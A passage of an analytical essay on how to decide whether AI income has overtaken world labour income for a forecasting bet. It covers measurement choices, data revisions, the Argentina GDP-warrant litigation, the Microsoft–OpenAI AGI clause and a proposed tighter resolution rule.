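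AI income could overtake labour income with capital's share well below 100%. If labour's share of GWP fell by half a point a year from 52.6%, it would reach 40% in about 25 years, and AI would be ahead if it earned more than two-thirds of the remaining 60%. But a straight line is a poor way to predict AI income, which starts tiny and multiplies. AI sales of $175 billion are about 0.15% of GWP. If they tripled each year for two years, they would still be 1.3% of GWP, which is less than the ILO's revision to its estimates of labour's share in the late 2010s. Capital's total share could therefore look almost normal until a few years before AI income overtook labour income.

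One commenter on the forum post thought Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very particular model of technological change. Another pointed out that his paper had circulated since 2015, so even the 2021 version came from a project that began well before ChatGPT.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated Nordhaus's tests. It keeps three of his signs: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops how readily capital replaces labour and productivity gains that the national accounts miss, because economists can't easily keep estimates of either up to date. It also drops a rising ratio of capital to output, because the ratio might fall in an economy that ran on machines, where each unit of capital might eventually produce more.

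The researchers added measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. In July 2026 they rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and they found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Productivity growth was neutral, while capital's share of income was one of the two measures rated as strong evidence. The evidence from information capital was mixed. Software and research made up a strikingly large share of all business assets, but the share of computing equipment had only recovered to its early-2000s level.

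For each measure, the researchers simulate what could have happened if its trend had gone flat in 2010. They call the evidence "strong" if the actual figure is higher than in 95% of the simulations. A measure that kept rising at its old pace can meet this threshold, and they describe capital's share as continuing its historical upward trend. The rating therefore doesn't distinguish the effects of AI from those of the automation, market power and accounting changes that were already raising capital's share.

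The Stanford researchers also trace a dollar spent on a product through its whole supply chain and measure how much of it goes to the owners of capital. If machines could build more machines without human help, that share would approach 100%. For electronics, it has been flat or falling slightly.

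## Why could credible estimates disagree about whether the threshold has been passed?

Two careful economists could work from the same accounts and disagree about whether AI income has passed labour income if they treated the self-employed, depreciation or in-house AI differently. The income test has no rule for how to treat any of these.

Suppose an economy produces 100 in a year. Employees receive 26, and the self-employed have a mixed income of 9. The owners of AI capital receive 28 from the AI services they sell, but 10 of that makes up for equipment wearing out or going out of date. Companies that run AI for themselves make another 6 in profit from it. The remaining 31 goes to others, such as landlords and owners of ordinary machines.

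### Nine answers for one economy

Labour income is 26 if an estimator counts none of the mixed income as pay for work, 32 if they count the conventional two-thirds, and 35 if they count all of it. AI income is 18 after depreciation, 28 before depreciation, and 34 when in-house use is also included. The table shows whether AI income is larger than labour income for each pair of estimates.

| | AI income 18 (net) | AI income 28 (gross) | AI income 34 (gross, with in-house use) |
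|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income 26 (no mixed income) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labour income 32 (two-thirds of it) | No | No | Yes |
| Labour income 35 (all of it) | No | No | No |

AI is ahead in three comparisons and behind in six, although nobody has made an arithmetical mistake or disputed a figure in the accounts.

Counting two-thirds of mixed income as labour income is only a convention, but it is easier to defend than counting none or all of it.

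Karabarbounis's rule, which splits mixed income in the same proportions as other income, has a better argument behind it but is easy to misapply. Employees receive 26 of the other 91, so the rule assigns labour 2.6 of the 9 in mixed income, raising labour income to 28.6, slightly more than AI's 28. But AI receives 28 of the same 91, so the rule also assigns AI 2.8, raising its income to 30.8, more than labour's. Applied to both, the rule always gives the same answer as ignoring mixed income. It also assumes that the self-employed use AI as heavily as companies do, which is doubtful for a street vendor.

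Barnett's wording supports using AI's gross income, because GWP is itself a gross measure. Net income is better for deciding who gains from AI, but less suited to a test based on shares of GWP. An estimator who used net income and included in-house use would get at most 24, less than any of the three labour figures.

In-house use should count in principle. GWP already includes the 6 from in-house use, and a company that stops renting AI and starts running its own hasn't become less automated. But the 6 is hard to measure because it is mixed in with the companies' other profit. If the true figure is between 2 and 10, gross AI income is between 30 and 38.

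The best-supported comparison is therefore probably 34 with 32. AI is ahead, but only because of the least reliable number in the accounts.

### One credible estimate, or most of them?

Barnett's rule requires "a credible estimate", which suggests one is enough. His question about 90% automation, also on Manifold, explicitly requires "at least one" authoritative analysis or high-quality article. The income test's text on Manifold allows for discretion if people dispute whether Yudkowsky has conceded, but has no such provision for disputes about the estimate.

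If a single estimate is enough to declare the threshold passed, the declaration will probably come too early. Suppose AI income is still below labour income, and 20 research teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding that it is higher. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one team makes this mistake is 88%. Real teams share data and methods, which lowers that chance, but a team that finds most of the economy automated has a more newsworthy result and so more reason to publish.

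Waiting for a consensus has the opposite problem. Nine analysts might each prefer a different one of the nine comparisons. The next table shows when enough of them would find AI ahead, for two rates at which AI income might grow relative to labour income.

| Analysts who must find AI ahead | Growth of 50% a year | Growth of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine | 8 months ago | 18 months ago |
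| Five of the nine | In 4 months | In 9 months |
| All nine | In 20 months | In 44 months |

Even at the faster rate, the analysts' earliest and latest dates for the crossing are 28 months apart. Yudkowsky's 24 months, counted from the earliest date, would end four months before the latest date.

A consensus could take longer still, because economists also have to read and check each other's work. The ILO reported a fall in labour's share in 2019 and took five years to revise most of it away. If economists agreed only in 2036 that AI income had overtaken labour income in early 2033, Yudkowsky's time would already have run out.

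A sensible reading of "credible" is somewhere in between. An estimate might qualify if it was based on published data, its choices were explicit, and other reasonable choices led to the same answer. By that standard, nobody could yet credibly say that the invented economy had passed the threshold.

### Late, revised and missing figures

Suppose AI income passes labour income in January 2031, so Yudkowsky has until January 2033. In July 2026, Our World in Data published the ILO series up to 2025. On the same schedule, the figure for 2031 would appear in July 2032, six months before the deadline. The Penn World Table, a dataset that economists often use to compare countries, is slower. The version released in October 2025 stops at 2023, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025). At that pace, the figure for 2031 would appear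 in October 2033, nine months too late. RyanBeck's Metaculus question about labour's share in 2030 already allows for such delays, as it isn't due to resolve until January 2032.

The ILO's newest figures could easily miss a sudden crossing because they are partly projections. Our World in Data cites the ILO's modelled estimates of May 2025, so the ILO seems to have produced the figure for 2025 before the year was half over.

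Later revisions to the data can change the result when the two shares are close. In December 2026, BLS raised its estimate of American productivity growth in the third quarter from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, and lowered its estimate of growth in unit labour costs by 1.3 percentage points. If prices didn't change, that revision would reduce labour's share by about 0.2 of a percentage point. A crossing that appeared in one release could disappear in the next, and Barnett doesn't say whether it would still count.

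Some countries' labour share data repeat the same value for several years, presumably because the compilers had no new one. The Penn World Table gives Kazakhstan a labour share of exactly 0.37342 in 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices for Kazakhstan* (2026). FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices for China* (2026) shows a share identical to fifteen decimal places in every year from 1952 to 1958. Better-known figures can also rest on data from few countries. In 2024 the ILO cited data from 36 countries when it reported that labour's share of world income had fallen by 0.6 percentage points since 2019, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024).

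Repeating old labour shares in later years would tend to delay when an estimate shows that the threshold has been passed. If the data still listed a labour share of 50% for countries with 15% of world GDP after their actual share had fallen to 30%, the world figure would be three percentage points too high.

If AI income exceeds labour income only briefly, the crossing might show up only in some data series. Suppose labour income is steady at 32, and AI income runs at annual rates of 33, 31, 30 and 30 over four quarters. An economist with quarterly data would find that AI income was higher in the first quarter, while one with annual data would find that it averaged 31 and never crossed.

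Estimates can also differ because the two shares come from series that don't match. The data company Haver Analytics excludes production taxes from the denominator and puts labour's share of American nonfarm business income at 61% in 2022. The BLS series includes those taxes and stood at 55.3% in early 2025. The different denominators probably account for most of that gap and may also affect the trend. Haver Analytics, with data up to early 2026, finds that AI investment has not yet lowered labour's share further, although the BLS figure had dropped by more than a point in a year.

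In the invented economy, a mismatch like this could reverse the result. Suppose production taxes make up 8 of the 31 that goes to everything else. Labour's 32 is 34.8% of income without those taxes, while AI's 34 is 34% of total output, so labour appears to be ahead. Leaving a country out of the AI estimate, as Exponential View does with China, can have the same effect. If the estimate left out a country with a tenth of the world's AI income, the 34 would become 30.6, which is below labour's 32.

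### Argentina's growth payments

Disputes over economic thresholds have already reached the courts. When Argentina restructured about $94 billion of defaulted debt in 2005 and 2010, it gave participating creditors extra securities that would pay out for any year in which GDP was high enough and had grown fast enough. The terms, described in the Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), named one statistical agency and set a minimum GDP for every year to 2034, and lawyers for both sides had studied the wording.

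The minimums were in 1993 prices. In March 2014 the agency switched to 2004 prices and changed what it counted as output. Growth for 2013 came out at 2.93%. Argentina calculated a minimum of 3.22% after adjusting for the switch, and paid nothing. Investors replied that the contract required a different adjustment, equivalent to measuring GDP in 1993 prices until the securities expired. Experts for both sides agreed that no statistical agency in the world had ever kept such an old series going. The English courts still sided with the investors, and Argentina owed about €1.3 billion.

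Growth in 2008 was 6.76% in 1993 prices but 3.10% in 2004 prices. The Court of Appeal observed that "'true' GDP does not exist as a real world concept", because statisticians can legitimately measure it in several ways.

City AM's *UK Supreme Court rejects hearing of Argentina’s £1bn bond case* reports that Argentina then lost its last chance to appeal, but the dispute continued. Quinn Emanuel, the investors' lawyers, put the unpaid amount at about €1.6 billion in their *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026). The court had ordered Argentina to produce figures for later years using a method close to the old one. The investors complain that the new figures start 12.5% below the level the court found for 2013, and have claimed another €1.58 billion for 2017, 2021 and 2022.

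Six hedge funds also sued in New York for $650 million over the 2013 payment. They lost because they had not met the conditions for suing, such as support from enough other investors, according to Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell. Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026) reports that the funds later won that support and sued again in January 2026.

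So a rule has to specify both a series and what happens when statisticians change their methods. Argentina's government also controlled the agency whose figures decided whether it had to pay. AI companies would have a similar conflict of interest if estimators relied on the companies' own accounts of AI income.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and artificial general intelligence

Microsoft and OpenAI had trouble with a threshold for AI itself. Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a commercial contract needs a more concrete definition.

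In 2023 the companies agreed that OpenAI would count as having reached AGI when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, which Willison puts at about $100 billion and Futurism at roughly $92 billion. This sounds more objective than the charter, but "the ability to generate" a profit is a forecast, so OpenAI could have claimed that ability years before it earned the money.

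Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Its executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing an AI coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. According to Futurism, some Microsoft executives thought the clause giving OpenAI this power was "arbitrary and unenforceable". OpenAI (2025) then announced that the two companies had agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and that OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so.

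That arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. The new deal also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company, so the difficulty of defining AGI may not have been the main reason for it. Still, with billions of dollars at stake, the two companies chose a fixed date over a condition that depended on AGI.

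### A threshold without a cliff

Disagreement about whether a threshold has been passed does less harm if little changes at that exact point. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any above 10%. If its profits were 2% of GWP, it would give away about a tenth of them.

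A $1 error in measuring the company's profits would change its donation by at most 50 cents, but if AI income and labour income were equal, a $1 error could change the result of the income test.

The proposal also avoids some of the income test's other problems. O'Keefe and colleagues would take GWP from a designated body such as the World Bank and count all the profits of a company and its subsidiaries, so nobody would have to separate AI income from the rest. But nobody has yet had a reason to contest it, because it is only a proposal. In an earlier version, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) worry that companies could escape their obligations through contractual loopholes or strategic accounting.

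An estimator could avoid the income test's sharp cutoff by reporting AI income as a percentage of labour income, which would be 106% in the best-supported comparison above. But Barnett's market requires a date, so it still needs a threshold.

### A tighter rule

Governments might one day need such a threshold too. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds".

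The income test could be tightened, though each part of the tighter rule has a drawback. The rule could require the gross income of the owners of AI capital, including in-house use, to exceed world labour income by at least 10% in two consecutive calendar years. Estimators would use the first published figures, and a panel chosen in advance would confirm the result.

For labour income, estimators would multiply each country's ILO labour share by its GDP at market exchange rates and add the results. Manifold's *Will labor's share of income decline in 2025?* also relies on a single named series. The ILO treats the self-employed more carefully than the two-thirds convention does, but its figures for many countries are modelled. To avoid Argentina's problem, the rule would follow whatever method the ILO was using that year. A change of method could then move the estimate past the threshold or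 keep it from getting there.

Using the first published figures gives a quick and final answer, even if it later proves wrong. Manifold's *What will US employment-population ratio for ages 25-54 be for these months?* uses the figures as they stand 72 hours after release, so it includes immediate corrections but not later revisions. If the ILO later raised labour's share by 1.5 percentage points, as it did for the late 2010s, the first figure would have understated labour income by about $1.8 trillion at today's GWP.

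There is no official series for AI income, so somebody would have to fund one. Korinek and McKelvey's method would be a good starting point if researchers could extend it beyond the United States and value in-house AI at the market rent of the computing it uses. Rents are easier to observe than AI's contribution to profit, but they could be much lower. If the in-house AI in the invented economy used computing that would rent for 2, AI income would be 30 instead of 34, which is less than labour income. The panel might therefore confirm the crossing later than it should.

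The 10% margin allows for ordinary errors, such as a 10% mistake in the rental price of chips, which would change Korinek and McKelvey's estimate by about the same percentage. With this margin, AI income of 34 against labour income of 32 would not be enough to pass the threshold. The margin would delay the crossing by about three months if AI income grew by 50% a year relative to labour income, and by about six months if it grew by 20%. But it can't make up for a missing definition, because across the nine comparisons AI income ranges from about half of labour income to 31% more than it.

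Requiring the crossing to last two years would rule out a brief one caused by a shortage of chips, but also a genuine one cut short by a slump in AI spending. It would also delay the panel's decision. If AI income passed labour income in January 2031, the ILO's figure for 2032 would appear around July 2033, six months after Yudkowsky's deadline. His 24 months would therefore have to start when the panel announced its decision, giving him about two and a half years more than Barnett's rule does.

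An expert panel would deal with whatever the rule failed to foresee, such as the ILO ending its series. A Forecasting Research Institute question, Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, names a St. Louis Fed study but allows an expert panel to choose a similar one. For the income test, Barnett and Yudkowsky could each pick an economist, and those two could pick a third. The economists would probably want to be paid, and they could still get the answer wrong. They would also need successors, since the market stays open until 2300.
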